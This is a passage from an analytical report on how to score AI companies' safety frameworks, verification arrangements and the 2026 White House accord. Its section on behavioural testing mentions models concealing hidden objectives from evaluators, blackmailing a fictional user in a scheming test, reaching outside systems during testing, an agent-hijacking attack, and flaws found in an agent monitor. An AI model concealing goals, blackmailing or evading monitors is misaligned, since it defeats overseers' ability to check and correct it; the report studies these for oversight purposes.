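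This makes the rubric better suited to judging a whole framework than to measuring what one promise adds. Six grades are also too coarse, since changing "may" to "will" in a single clause would rarely raise a criterion's grade from C to B. Alaga and colleagues acknowledge that graders may struggle to tell neighbouring grades apart, and that the rubric doesn't weight its seven criteria even though they probably differ in importance. They illustrated the rubric with invented frameworks and did not grade real ones.

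SaferAI graded twelve real frameworks using a benchmark adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation, nuclear power and finance. The benchmark has 65 weighted criteria in four equally weighted dimensions: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them with safeguards, and governing the process. On each criterion, a framework receives 0, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 or 100 per cent, where 0 means that the company doesn't mention the subject and 100 means the highest possible standard. Two researchers divided the initial scoring between them, and two others reviewed all 780 scores for consistency.

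| Company | Overall | Governance | Treatment | Identification | Analysis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 49% | 41% | 26% | 21% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 35% | 38% | 32% | 28% |
| G42 | 24% | 38% | 24% | 17% | 18% |
| Meta | 21% | 15% | 20% | 23% | 27% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 12% | 27% | 22% | 21% |
| Microsoft | 18% | 25% | 28% | 7% | 13% |
| Amazon | 18% | 21% | 23% | 11% | 16% |
| xAI | 16% | 16% | 5% | 22% | 21% |
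| NVIDIA | 16% | 23% | 14% | 14% | 11% |
| Magic | 11% | 10% | 8% | 12% | 14% |
| Naver | 10% | 18% | 8% | 7% | 7% |
| Cohere | 8% | 7% | 12% | 7% | 5% |
| Median | 18% | 20% | 21% | 16% | 17% |
| Best provisions combined | 54% | 75% | 54% | 47% | 39% |

The last row is for an imaginary company that adopts the best provision on each criterion. It scores 54 per cent, so the industry has collectively already written down much stronger commitments than any single developer has made. The gap between this company and the median is widest in governance, perhaps because banks and nuclear operators have long had risk committees and risk officers that AI companies could copy. In risk analysis, the best provisions together score only 39 per cent, and some of the necessary methods may not exist yet.

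Companies other than the leading developers (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta) have the highest-scoring provision on 16 of the 65 criteria. SaferAI suggests that these other companies could have practices worth copying, but may also find ambitious promises easier to publish because they are under less pressure to carry them out.

The frameworks are least precise on the points where precision would most constrain the companies. None gives a measurable standard for safeguards against misuse, such as a maximum success rate for jailbreaks. None defines how much risk the company will accept by combining the severity of a harm with its probability.

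SaferAI helped write G42's framework, which came third among those it scored. It discloses this and publishes the quotations and reasoning behind every score so that readers can check them. G42's high score does not necessarily mean that the scorers were biased, since a company advised by people who favour certain criteria will probably satisfy more of them. Excluding G42 would leave the median of the other eleven frameworks at 18 per cent but might lower the 54 per cent figure, because G42 has the best provision on several criteria, including outside audits.

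### From adequacy to excess

SaferAI's scores measure adequacy, so a score of 34 per cent does not show how much of the framework was new. The scores also mostly leave out stringency, because SaferAI checks whether a framework describes a process, not whether the process is good. A company could get credit for having capability thresholds even if it set them too high to catch a dangerous model.

SaferAI's scores combine firmness with the amount of detail. "We may consider" scores lower than "we will", but OpenAI and xAI both received 50 per cent on halting development. On the four-step scale, xAI's "may" scores 0, while OpenAI's undertaking to halt scores at least 2/3. Anyone who wants to measure depth alone can rescore the quotations SaferAI published.

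An assessor could adapt the method to measure excess by applying the same criteria to the baseline. Let pᵢ be the new commitment's score on criterion i, bᵢ the baseline's score and wᵢ the criterion's weight, with all the weights adding up to 1. Then:

excess = Σ wᵢ × max(0, pᵢ − bᵢ)

An invented example with four equally weighted criteria shows why the subtraction has to take place criterion by criterion:

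| Criterion | Baseline | New commitment | Gain | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability thresholds | 50% | 75% | 25 | 0 |
| Security of model weights | 25% | 25% | 0 | 0 |
| Outside testing | 0% | 50% | 50 | 0 |
| Monitoring after release | 25% | 0% | 0 | 25 |
| Average | 25% | 37.5% | 18.75 | 6.25 |

The overall score rises by 12.5 points, which is the excess of 18.75 points minus a loss of 6.25 points on monitoring. If the baseline is a law, the loss doesn't matter, because the law still requires the developer to monitor its models. If the baseline is the developer's own earlier framework and the new text replaces it, nothing requires the monitoring any more, and the assessor should report the loss as well as the excess.

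### Comparing a framework with its earlier versions

A company's earlier framework is a convenient baseline because it usually covers the same subjects in similar words. While SaferAI was studying their frameworks, xAI revised its own between February and August 2025, and Google DeepMind went from version 2.0 to 3.0. The table lists some of the changes SaferAI found, with their scores on the four-step scale. The score for the capability threshold assumes that the company has firmly committed to act when a model reaches it.

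| Company and subject | Earlier text | Later text | Change in score |
|---|---|---|---|
| xAI: outside tests of safeguards | Commits to tests by outside red teams | "May" give vetted red teams unredacted versions of its publications | 2/3 to 0 |
| xAI: informing law enforcement | Commits to notify "immediately" | "May notify" | 2/3 to 0 |
| Google DeepMind: updating the safety case, a structured argument that a model is safe enough | "Will be updated" through red-teaming and revised threat models | "May be updated if deemed necessary" | 2/3 to 0 |
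| Google DeepMind: threshold for automated AI research | Substantially faster progress than in 2020–2024, for example twice as fast | Substantially faster progress than "historical rates" | 1 to 2/3 |
| Google DeepMind: internal review | Names three councils | "Appropriate governance function" | 1 to 2/3 |

The first three changes made commitments less firm, and the last two made them less precise. Under version 2.0 of Google DeepMind's framework, an outsider who learned that a model had made AI research 2.5 times as fast as in 2020–2024 could conclude that the model had reached the threshold. Under version 3.0, the company could reply that it meant a different historical period, or that it did not consider the acceleration substantial.

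These examples don't show the net effect of either revision, because SaferAI's tables list only changes that lowered a score. A company may also have improved its internal practice while simplifying its public text, or found that an earlier promise was badly designed. But neither company clearly justified the changes, so outsiders cannot tell whether a change fixed a problem or weakened the commitment.

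The timing of a revision can make it more plausible that the revision was a retreat. xAI's draft framework set specific capability thresholds. Grok 4, released in July 2025, exceeded the thresholds for cyber capabilities, and the final framework, published in August, no longer included them.

The comparison also has to use the version in force when the company makes a new promise. Google DeepMind has since moved to version 3.1, so a pledge it made in December 2026 should be compared with that text, not version 3.0. The August 2025 version of xAI's framework is a fair baseline only for pledges made while it applied. But comparing each version only with the previous one can hide a gradual decline, which a second comparison with the strongest earlier version would reveal.

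### Anthropic's pause commitment

The pause commitment that Anthropic removed in February 2026 is harder to score because people disagree about how firm it was. The company's original policy, as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, "implicitly" required it to pause training if it could not keep up with its own safety procedures. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) described the policy as a public commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards. But according to GovAI, a footnote let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor reached the same capability level without equivalent safeguards.

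Anthropic would have decided for itself whether this exception applied, so a strict assessor might score every promise the exception covered one step lower. The table shows the earlier policy's scores with and without this deduction.

| Subject | Earlier policy, ignoring the exception | Earlier policy, allowing for it | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pausing if safeguards are inadequate | 2/3 | 1/3 | 0 |
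| Maintaining current safeguards against chemical and biological weapons | 2/3 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| Publishing regular assessments of overall risk | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Publishing goals for future safety work | 0 | 0 | 1/3 |

Under the strict reading, the loss of the pause commitment looks smaller, and the promise about current safeguards becomes a gain because Anthropic now makes it regardless of what competitors do. A simple sum of the changes gives Version 3.0 a gain of 2/3 of a point if the exception is ignored and 4/3 if it is counted.

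Both totals are misleading because they leave out how demanding each commitment is. A risk report takes staff time, whereas a pause could make Anthropic lose its position in the market. The reports also add less to what the law requires than to what the earlier policy required. GovAI notes that developers already have to give the authorities broadly the same information under SB 53 and the EU Code, so much of what the reports add is making it public.

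Anthropic also weakened some promises about future models. The old policy required the company to protect model weights against theft by states once models reached a higher level of capability, but this is now a recommendation to the whole industry. Once a model could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic, the old policy also required a written case that risks were acceptable. Anthropic no longer commits to producing one.

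Anthropic (2026) gave three main reasons for the revision. First, its capability thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, but this didn't prove that they were dangerous, and laboratory trials took so long that more powerful models were available before the trials ended. Second, the political climate in the United States had turned against regulation. Third, some of the safeguards needed for more capable models might be impossible for one company to achieve alone. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that one executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

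Not all of these reasons support dropping the pause. When it was unclear whether a model had reached a threshold, Anthropic had applied the stricter safeguards as a precaution, and it could have kept doing so. A pause commitment exists for cases where a safeguard is impossible to build. The decision therefore rests mainly on competition, and on Anthropic's belief that less responsible developers would take the lead if it stopped alone.

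Holden Karnofsky, who led the revision, argues in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy, and had warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. He accepts that people could easily get the impression of a stronger commitment. A commenter on the copy posted to the forum LessWrong quoted an earlier article about such policies, which mentioned delaying development "if needed", and thought it would be odd if this had meant delaying only when other developers did so too.

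GovAI's analysts were mainly worried that Anthropic's revised policy would make it more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks, and that other companies would use the revision as an excuse to weaken their own policies. They later took a more positive view, partly because they had never thought a pause likely and preferred an honest policy to one Anthropic would not follow. But they argue that Anthropic could have made more unconditional promises without giving up much, such as minimum spending on its safety goals or board approval before deploying highly capable models.

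Later revisions, including Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, have kept the new structure. In November, Anthropic paused anyway. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), an essay on slowing AI development. According to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, he wrote that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models and delayed the early training of its next model by six weeks. He called the training delay proactive and said no particular security or safety risk had caused it. Anthropic also said it would wait 14 days before using newly trained AI to research future models.

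The waiting period is a firm and precise commitment, so it scores 1. The pause and the delay are conduct, so they raise the existing-practice baseline but do not oblige Anthropic to do the same for later models. If the company now promised a government that it would pause whenever its safeguards were inadequate, the promise would add 2/3 compared with Version 3.0. Compared with Version 2.2, it would add nothing if one ignores that version's exception, or 1/3 if one counts the exception and the new promise has none.

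### Promises that depend on competitors

Other companies' safeguards, like Anthropic's, can depend on what other developers do. In the frameworks that SaferAI studied, Meta's threshold applied only if a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario, so a model that only matched a dangerous rival might not reach it. Version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's framework, unlike version 2.0, allowed the company to justify a deployment by how little it increased risk relative to competitors' models. A clause in OpenAI's framework let the company consider competitors' practices.

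There is a reasonable case for such clauses. If a competitor has already released a model that can help novices build a weapon, withholding a similar one may prevent little additional harm. The Frontier Model Forum, the industry body, has also warned that fixed thresholds could disadvantage careful developers.

If commitments limit risk only relative to models already available, standards can fall across the industry without anyone breaking a promise. Suppose every developer may release a model that is at most 5 per cent riskier than the riskiest one available. Ten successive releases could then raise the risk to 1.05¹⁰, or about 1.63, times its original level.

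The clause that lets Anthropic weaken its restrictions became broader over time. The first version of its policy allowed this only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer being about to cause a global catastrophe. From the second version on, Anthropic could do so if a competitor was about to pass one of the company's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic would then have to acknowledge the overall risk and invest significantly in making the case for regulation to the US government.

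Before Version 3.0 of its policy, Anthropic would start with strong safeguards and could weaken them if competitors did not have similar ones. Under Version 3.0, it starts with weaker safeguards and adopts stronger ones if competitors do so too or if it has a clear lead.

The two rules can lead to opposite results, though they may sound equivalent. Suppose two developers are equally advanced. If both follow the old rule, each starts with strong safeguards and has no reason to weaken them, because it sees that the other has them too. If both follow the new rule, they start with weaker safeguards, and neither has a reason to strengthen its own when it sees that the other's are also weaker.

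An assessor can score a clause of this kind twice, once assuming that competitors have equivalent safeguards and once assuming that they don't. Meta's promise to stop development if its safeguards failed might score 2/3 if no other model enabled the same scenario, and 0 if one did. The lower score could apply as soon as a competitor released such a model, even if Meta's framework hadn't changed.

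Competitor clauses can also raise standards. Anthropic now commits to making a significant effort to match a competitor's safeguards if it has strong evidence that they are more effective and the cost is comparable. This scores only 1/3 because Anthropic can meet the commitment by making the effort, even if it fails. Members of the International Monetary Fund have a similar obligation to "endeavor" to follow certain policies. The clause requires nothing if no competitor has better safeguards, but a single developer that improved its own could give Anthropic more to do.

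## Who can check that a commitment is kept

A company may promise firmly and precisely that outside experts will test every major model, yet be the only party that knows whether the tests took place. Verification is the means by which someone other than the people responsible can find out. Five questions describe it, and an assessor can score each answer 0, 1/2 or 1:

| Question | 0 | 1/2 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
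| How independent is the checker? | The staff responsible for the promise | A separate internal team, or an outsider whom the developer selects or pays | An outsider whom the developer neither selects nor pays |
| What can the checker see? | What the public can see | Non-public material that the developer selects | Whatever the checker considers relevant, apart from a few fixed exclusions |
| What does the checker examine? | Whether a procedure exists | Whether staff followed it | Whether it achieved the promised result |
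| What does the public learn? | Only the developer's account, or nothing | The checker's findings, but the developer approves them or limits the evidence | The checker's findings, with only narrow redactions |
| What follows from a failure? | Nothing beyond bad publicity | The developer's own rules require a response | An outside body can impose a penalty or stop a release |

The verification score is the average of the five scores. If a developer promises only to follow a procedure, such as holding a board review before each release, a check that it did so scores 1, because following the procedure is the promised result.

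*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* uses a definition of accountability with three conditions: others can observe what an organisation does, a competent body can make it justify itself, and that body can impose consequences. An evaluator who publishes a critical report meets the first condition and perhaps part of the second.

### From self-declaration to inspection

The common arrangements usually rank as follows, from weakest to strongest:

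1. Self-declaration: the developer says that it kept its promise.
2. Published evidence: the developer releases test results or other records that outsiders can examine.
3. Internal audit: a separate team inside the company checks the work.
4. Invited outside testing: the developer lets specialists test a particular model or safeguard.
5. Full external audit: an outside auditor compares the company's records, systems and conduct with a standard and reports a conclusion.
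6. Government inspection: officials can demand access by law.

A strong internal check can be better than a weak external one. METR tested early versions of GPT-4 and Claude, but *Clarifying METR's auditing role* explains that this work was not an audit. METR had too little access for a proper evaluation, no right to tell outsiders what it found, and no formal agreement that its results would affect the release. An internal auditor with full access could have learned much more, although the public might never have heard the findings.

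Internal and outside reviewers can also work together. According to METR, when it reviewed Anthropic's 2025 report on the risk of sabotage by its models, the company gave it the unredacted report, interviews with key employees and a draft review by an internal team. The internal team contributed its knowledge of the company, and METR could publish an outside opinion.

Government testing may also depend on the company's invitation. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes voluntary tests by the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The center found two new security vulnerabilities in ChatGPT Agent, a product that can operate a computer for its user. It combined them with a method of hijacking the agent to build an attack that worked about half the time. The testing was effective, but it counts as invited outside testing rather than inspection because OpenAI could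 have declined it.

### What three companies promised

In the frameworks that SaferAI graded in 2025, G42 promised annual external audits, Anthropic promised periodic outside reviews of whether it had followed its procedures, and OpenAI promised outside testing of its safeguards. G42's promise looks the broadest, but how thorough an audit is depends on what the auditor is allowed to see. Anthropic's reviewer could confirm that the company had completed every required risk assessment even if the assessments were badly argued. OpenAI's testers could show that a safeguard fails without learning whether the company followed its release rules.

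Anthropic's 2026 policy keeps the procedural review. In practice the company has gone further, and METR has also reviewed the reasoning in several of its risk reports. OpenAI's governance framework only allows for outside input, but the company has repeatedly invited outsiders to test its models and methods. If either company promised to continue these reviews, the promise would go further beyond its earlier commitments than beyond its existing practice.

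### How much assurance an audit gives

The word "audit" can describe very different amounts of work. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for how confident an auditor can be in a conclusion. The levels do not measure safety, so an auditor working at a high level could still conclude that a company's safeguards are very poor.

| Level | Duration and rough cost | What auditors can see | What they can detect | What they can miss |
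|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months; $300,000–$600,000 | Answers from several versions of a model, with safety filters on or off, and some internal information | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal; glaring gaps in documents | Differences between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment |
| AAL-2, moderate | Several months; $1 million or more | Part of the model's internal workings, samples of test logs, records of decisions, staff in several departments | Negligence, selective reporting of good results, departures from policy in the areas examined | Problems in areas not examined; secret training runs |
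| AAL-3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | All models, training data and relevant internal communications | Most concealment, including large undisclosed training runs | Very sophisticated deception; compromised hardware |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | All of this, plus tamper-evident records and short-notice inspections of facilities | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Entirely new methods of evasion |

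Brundage and colleagues call their cost estimates very uncertain. In January 2026 they considered only AAL-1 achievable, and counted METR's review of the sabotage report among the first examples. They expected AAL-2 to become possible by mid-2026, and the two higher levels in 2027 at the earliest, if substantial investment began soon. They recommend AAL-1 for frontier developers in general and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced.

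The levels differ largely in how well they guard against what Brundage and colleagues call abstraction errors, in which an auditor draws a conclusion about a whole company from one part of it. For example, an auditor might correctly find that a public chatbot is well controlled, while employees use a riskier model with wider permissions. A developer can also change a filter or give a model a new tool soon after the audit. At AAL-2, auditors check that the model they examined is the one that customers use, and at AAL-3 they monitor changes continuously.

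Several of the paper's authors work at METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which carry out such assessments and could benefit from more demand for them. The scale is still useful for scoring promises because it specifies what each level cannot detect. An assessor should give a promised audit the lowest level that would satisfy its wording. A promise of "an annual external audit" that doesn't specify access would therefore count as AAL-1 at most.

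### Evaluators inside the companies

On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei pledged to embed outside evaluators in Anthropic. Sam Altman of OpenAI matched the pledge the same day and promised evaluators "employee-like access", according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that earlier, after the Hugging Face breach, three outside researchers had a total of only six days on site at OpenAI. They had to delegate much of their analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's.

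The main dispute was over control of publication. Amodei had said that evaluators should publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI had endorsed "editorial independence". *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) describes seven principles for assessors that OpenAI published on 22 September, which included time to fix problems before a report appears. But two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that on 5 October Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict editorial control (*Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*). Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all its discussions, and OpenAI denied seeking approval rights over the full text of reports.

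The final terms were more generous, particularly at Anthropic. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* announced on 15 October 2026 that a METR team had begun work inside the company. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed on 16 November, naming Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors. The table compares the METR team at Anthropic with the Apollo team at OpenAI. The METR details come from NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* and Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*. The Apollo details come mainly from Apollo's announcement, as quoted at length in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* by the blogger thezvi.

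| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people | Six people for four months |
| Systems and records | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk assessment teams can use | Selected models, training data, test results and monitoring systems |
| Staff | Anthropic encourages employees to share information as they would with a colleague | Pre-approved employees; Apollo must involve OpenAI before a substantive conversation with anyone else |
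| Exclusions | Customer data, legally privileged material and, usually, model architecture | Information that OpenAI withholds for technical, security or intellectual-property reasons |
| Publication | No veto; Anthropic can require narrow redactions, which METR can publicly dispute | OpenAI can request redactions of confidential material, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable |

Apollo will examine whether OpenAI's models could secretly work against the company and whether its safeguards would detect this. If an employee tells Apollo something important, Apollo can publish it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions.

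That rule depends on employees being willing to talk. In October OpenAI dismissed three employees, saying they had violated its policies on sensitive information. Two of them believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*, and OpenAI disputed this. Whichever account is right, employees who believe the two who were dismissed will probably be less candid with Apollo.

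OpenAI has kept Altman's pledge only in part. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio that none of the assessors can read the company's internal Slack messages and that only two seem able to talk to employees. Ordinary employees don't have these limits. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded assessments exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the relationships. It also acknowledged that METR's assessment would be narrower than METR had proposed. Mother Jones, whose parent organisation has sued OpenAI, does not consider the programme truly independent. thezvi welcomes the programme as voluntary but agrees that it falls short of the pledge.

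Anthropic's agreement with METR comes much closer to employee-like access, but Anthropic's other evaluators have weaker terms. The company is developing three tiers for evaluators. Those in the lowest tier, such as the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio, need Anthropic's approval to publish. The middle tier removes that requirement, and the highest adds employee-like access.

Anthropic also says that evaluators should not depend on it financially or operationally. According to METR's *Featured Research*, METR accepts no payment for this work, though companies have given it model access and free usage. But Anthropic will pay Accenture, its first named embedded evaluator, and the two already run a joint business group, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no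 other significant business with the companies they assess. Accenture may be too large to depend on Anthropic's fees, but it has a commercial reason to avoid embarrassing a partner.

On the five questions, METR's arrangement at Anthropic scores 1/2 for independence, because Anthropic chose METR, and 1 each for access, examining results and publication. It scores 0 for consequences, because METR can publish a bad result but cannot stop a release. The average is 0.7. Apollo's arrangement scores 1/2 each for access and publication and matches METR's on the other three questions, so its average is 0.5. Both arrangements have some features of AAL-2, such as staff interviews and non-public records, but Apollo's scope is too narrow to support a conclusion about OpenAI as a whole.

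By early December 2026, the pledges had led to more access for outside assessors than published findings. METR had reviewed two sections of Anthropic's August risk report, but it had been reviewing such reports since 2025. On 22 October, before OpenAI announced its embedded assessors, METR reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research had found several new vulnerabilities in a three-week test of OpenAI's system for monitoring internal AI agents. If Apollo's four-month assessment began with OpenAI's announcement, it will run until March 2027. The companies had also agreed to hire external auditors by 31 December under a separate White House accord.

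### What tests of behaviour cannot establish

Even an evaluator with wide access may be unable to verify some promises. Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, argue as follows:

1. Laws and policies increasingly ask for evidence that a model lacks certain properties, such as hidden objectives.
2. Most safety tests only observe what the model does.
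3. A model that conceals a hidden objective during tests can behave exactly like a model that has none.
4. Passing such tests therefore cannot establish that the objective is absent.

They accept that behavioural tests are enough for other claims, such as whether a model has a particular ability or how biased its answers are. A single success can prove that a model has an ability, but a model could pass any number of tests and still have a hidden objective.

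A passed test can still be evidence. Suppose an evaluator thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that a model has a hidden objective, and a model without one always passes. If a model with one passes with probability q, the chance that a model has a hidden objective after it passes is:

0.1q / (0.1q + 0.9)

If the model always conceals its objective, q is 1 and the chance stays at 10 per cent. If q is 0.5, the chance falls to about 5 per cent, and if q is 0.1, to about 1 per cent. Nobody knows q, and it may rise as models become better at recognising tests.

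Seth and Sankarapu propose adding evidence from inside the model. One method is the linear probe, a simple classifier that looks for patterns in a model's internal activity. In a study they cite, probes caught 95 to 99 per cent of deceptive responses while wrongly flagging 1 per cent of honest ones. Even at that accuracy, about half of a probe's warnings would be false if only 100 of 10,000 responses were deceptive, because it would catch about 97 deceptive responses and wrongly flag 99 honest ones. Seth and Sankarapu say these methods are not yet mature enough to fill the gap.

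The other obstacle is access, because a probe needs the model's internal data. The analysis assumes the access that evaluators routinely had in 2024 and 2025, so the embedded programmes may have narrowed the gap in access since then. At OpenAI, Goodfire analyses models' internal workings during training, but the "primary audience" for its work is OpenAI's own researchers, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

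A failed test also needs interpretation. In 2025 the UK's AI Security Institute criticised many tests of "scheming" (secret misbehaviour by a model) for relying on anecdotes and lacking control conditions. In one well-known experiment, models threatened to blackmail a fictional user after researchers had deliberately closed off other options. In Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?*, researchers say that such tests show what a model can do in particular circumstances, even if they don't show that it will do so in ordinary use. The blackmail result would break a promise that a model will never blackmail anyone, but might not break one about its normal behaviour.

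These limits matter less for the many commitments that concern what a company does. An auditor can check whether a company ran a test or published a report without knowing anything about a model's hidden objectives, and does not need to check every case. Suppose a developer promised outside tests for all its releases but skipped them for three of the last ten. An auditor who examined four releases at random would find at least one violation with probability:

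1 − C(7,4) / C(10,4) = 1 − 35/210 ≈ 83%

Here C(n,k) is the number of ways to choose k releases from n. If the developer chose the four releases, it could reduce that probability to zero, so material that the developer selects earns only half a point for access.

Limited checks have found weaknesses in companies' claims. In May 2026, METR (2026) concluded that Anthropic's risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated AI research. The report relied partly on a survey about how people used Anthropic's model, which METR thought was weak evidence about overall risk because of its small sample and wording. A review that checked only whether Anthropic had followed the required procedures could have passed the same report. METR's finding did not prove that the risk was high or that Anthropic had broken a promise.

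### A separate score or a discount

One could treat verification as a discount on depth by multiplying the two scores. This reflects the reasonable view that a promise is worth less if nobody can check it. But the product can hide very different problems:

| Commitment | Depth | Verification | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| A firm, testable promise; an internal team checks only that a procedure exists, using documents it is given, and publishes nothing | 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
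| An aim; an invited evaluator with wide access tests the results, but the developer approves its report | 1/3 | 0.6 | 0.2 |

The first developer needs better verification, while the second needs to make a firmer promise. A discount also wrongly implies that a developer keeps only a fifth of a promise that has a verification score of 0.2, when it may be keeping all of it.

Verification should have its own score, especially when measuring excess. California can already fine large developers that break their own published frameworks. On the five questions, California's law alone scores 1 for consequences and 0 for the rest, an average of 0.2. Suppose a developer promised to let an evaluator check its compliance on the terms METR has at Anthropic. The requirement would be no deeper, so the excess depth would be zero, and multiplying it by verification would still give zero. Yet the verification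 score would rise from 0.2 to 0.9, because the evaluator could find and publish a violation and the state could penalise it.

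## Combining the measures into a score, tried on the 2026 White House accord

Someone who has worked out what a commitment covers and how firmly it binds may still want a single figure for how much it adds. One way to get it is to divide the commitment into items, such as internal monitoring and outside audits, and score each item on the four-step depth scale, from 0 for no undertaking to 1 for a firm and testable one. The excess formula introduced for whole frameworks then works for these depth scores too. With pᵢ for the promised depth of item i, bᵢ for its depth in the baseline and wᵢ for its weight:

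- excess = Σ wᵢ × max(0, pᵢ − bᵢ);
- withdrawals = Σ wᵢ × max(0, bᵢ − pᵢ) if the new text replaces the old one, and 0 if the old one stays in force.

The formula totals withdrawals separately so that gains cannot offset them. It is an illustration, not a published index, and the companies scored below are invented.

The score accounts for coverage through the choice of items. An item can be a single cell of a coverage grid, such as cyberattack tests for hosted models. If that cell is empty in the baseline, bᵢ is 0 and the score counts the full depth of a promise there. Verification is still scored separately.

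### The accord of 29 September 2026

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is short enough to score by hand, at 308 words according to KSL's *In Silicon Valley, AI founders cheer Trump's calls*. President Trump signed it with executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. "Super intelligence" is his administration's preferred term for AI. The accord describes four layers of controls and audits, which Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* quotes at length:

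- Internal controls monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, during both training and deployment. They cover areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and should ensure that models do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways.
- An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
- An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
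- An independent committee of the board receives reports from everyone involved and ensures that the company fixes what they find.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices. National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* points out that many companies outside AI already use this structure of management controls, internal testing, independent testing and board oversight.

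The accord's wording on hacking followed incidents in which models reached outside systems during testing. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) notes that Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had all disclosed such cases. This part of the accord covers a stage of development that the 2023 White House commitments missed.

### Whether the companies committed to anything

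Before listing the layers, the signatories write that "we believe each company should implement" them, and at the end they write that "each of our companies are committed to doing this", whether or not a law requires it. On the depth scale, a belief about what companies should do scores 1/3, and a firm undertaking without a testable standard scores 2/3. Every layer's score therefore depends on which of the two sentences the assessor uses.

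A former US official argues for the literal reading in Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump's AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*. The official's team negotiated agreements for the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), which can make companies accept conditions on deals involving foreign investors. By law, those agreements must be effective, verifiable, monitorable, and enforceable. The official argues that a government lawyer would immediately strike "believe" and "should" from such an agreement, because nobody could ever show that a company had broken terms worded that way. The accord uses "will" only in the promise to hold regular meetings.

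The closing sentence is the main evidence for the firm reading. The statement about what companies should do covers every company that trains and deploys frontier models. The six signatories could not make promises for the rest, so it was natural to write "should" for the industry and add a separate sentence for themselves. Mark Zuckerberg shared the firm reading. In a post that The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) reproduces, he wrote that the leaders of every major American lab "have committed to implementing" the controls and audits. Mascellino also treats the signatories as committed regardless of future legislation.

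The firm reading is only slightly more convincing, because companies often write that they are "committed to" quality or diversity without promising any particular action, and a careful drafter could have written "each of our companies will do this". Other participants' remarks don't settle the question. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Dario Amodei told reporters the accord was only "a start", while David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. Trump called the accord "morally binding", conceding that it has no legal force.

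Neither reading justifies a score of 1. AI governance expert Luiza Jarovsky objects that the accord does not define "alignment" or "robust internal controls" or propose a way to measure them, as Nautilus' *“Morally Binding” AI Safety Pledge Mocked* reports. Kimberlee Weatherall, a law professor at the University of Sydney, says that companies can define safety on their own terms. An outsider who knew everything about a company's controls could still disagree with the company about whether they were robust.

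The CFIUS tests also raise questions that a depth score leaves out. Whether an agreement is effective depends mostly on how demanding it is. The other two tests concern verification, and the accord does moderately well on the five questions about who can check a promise:

| Question | Score | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Independence | 1/2 | The auditor is an outsider, but the company can choose and pay it |
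| Access | 1/2 | Assessing controls requires non-public material, but the company can choose what to provide |
| What the auditor examines | 1/2 | It must check how the controls operate, but the company decides what they are intended to do |
| Publication | 0 | The company does not have to publish the findings |
| Consequences | 1/2 | The board committee must ensure that the company fixes problems, but no outside body can penalise it |

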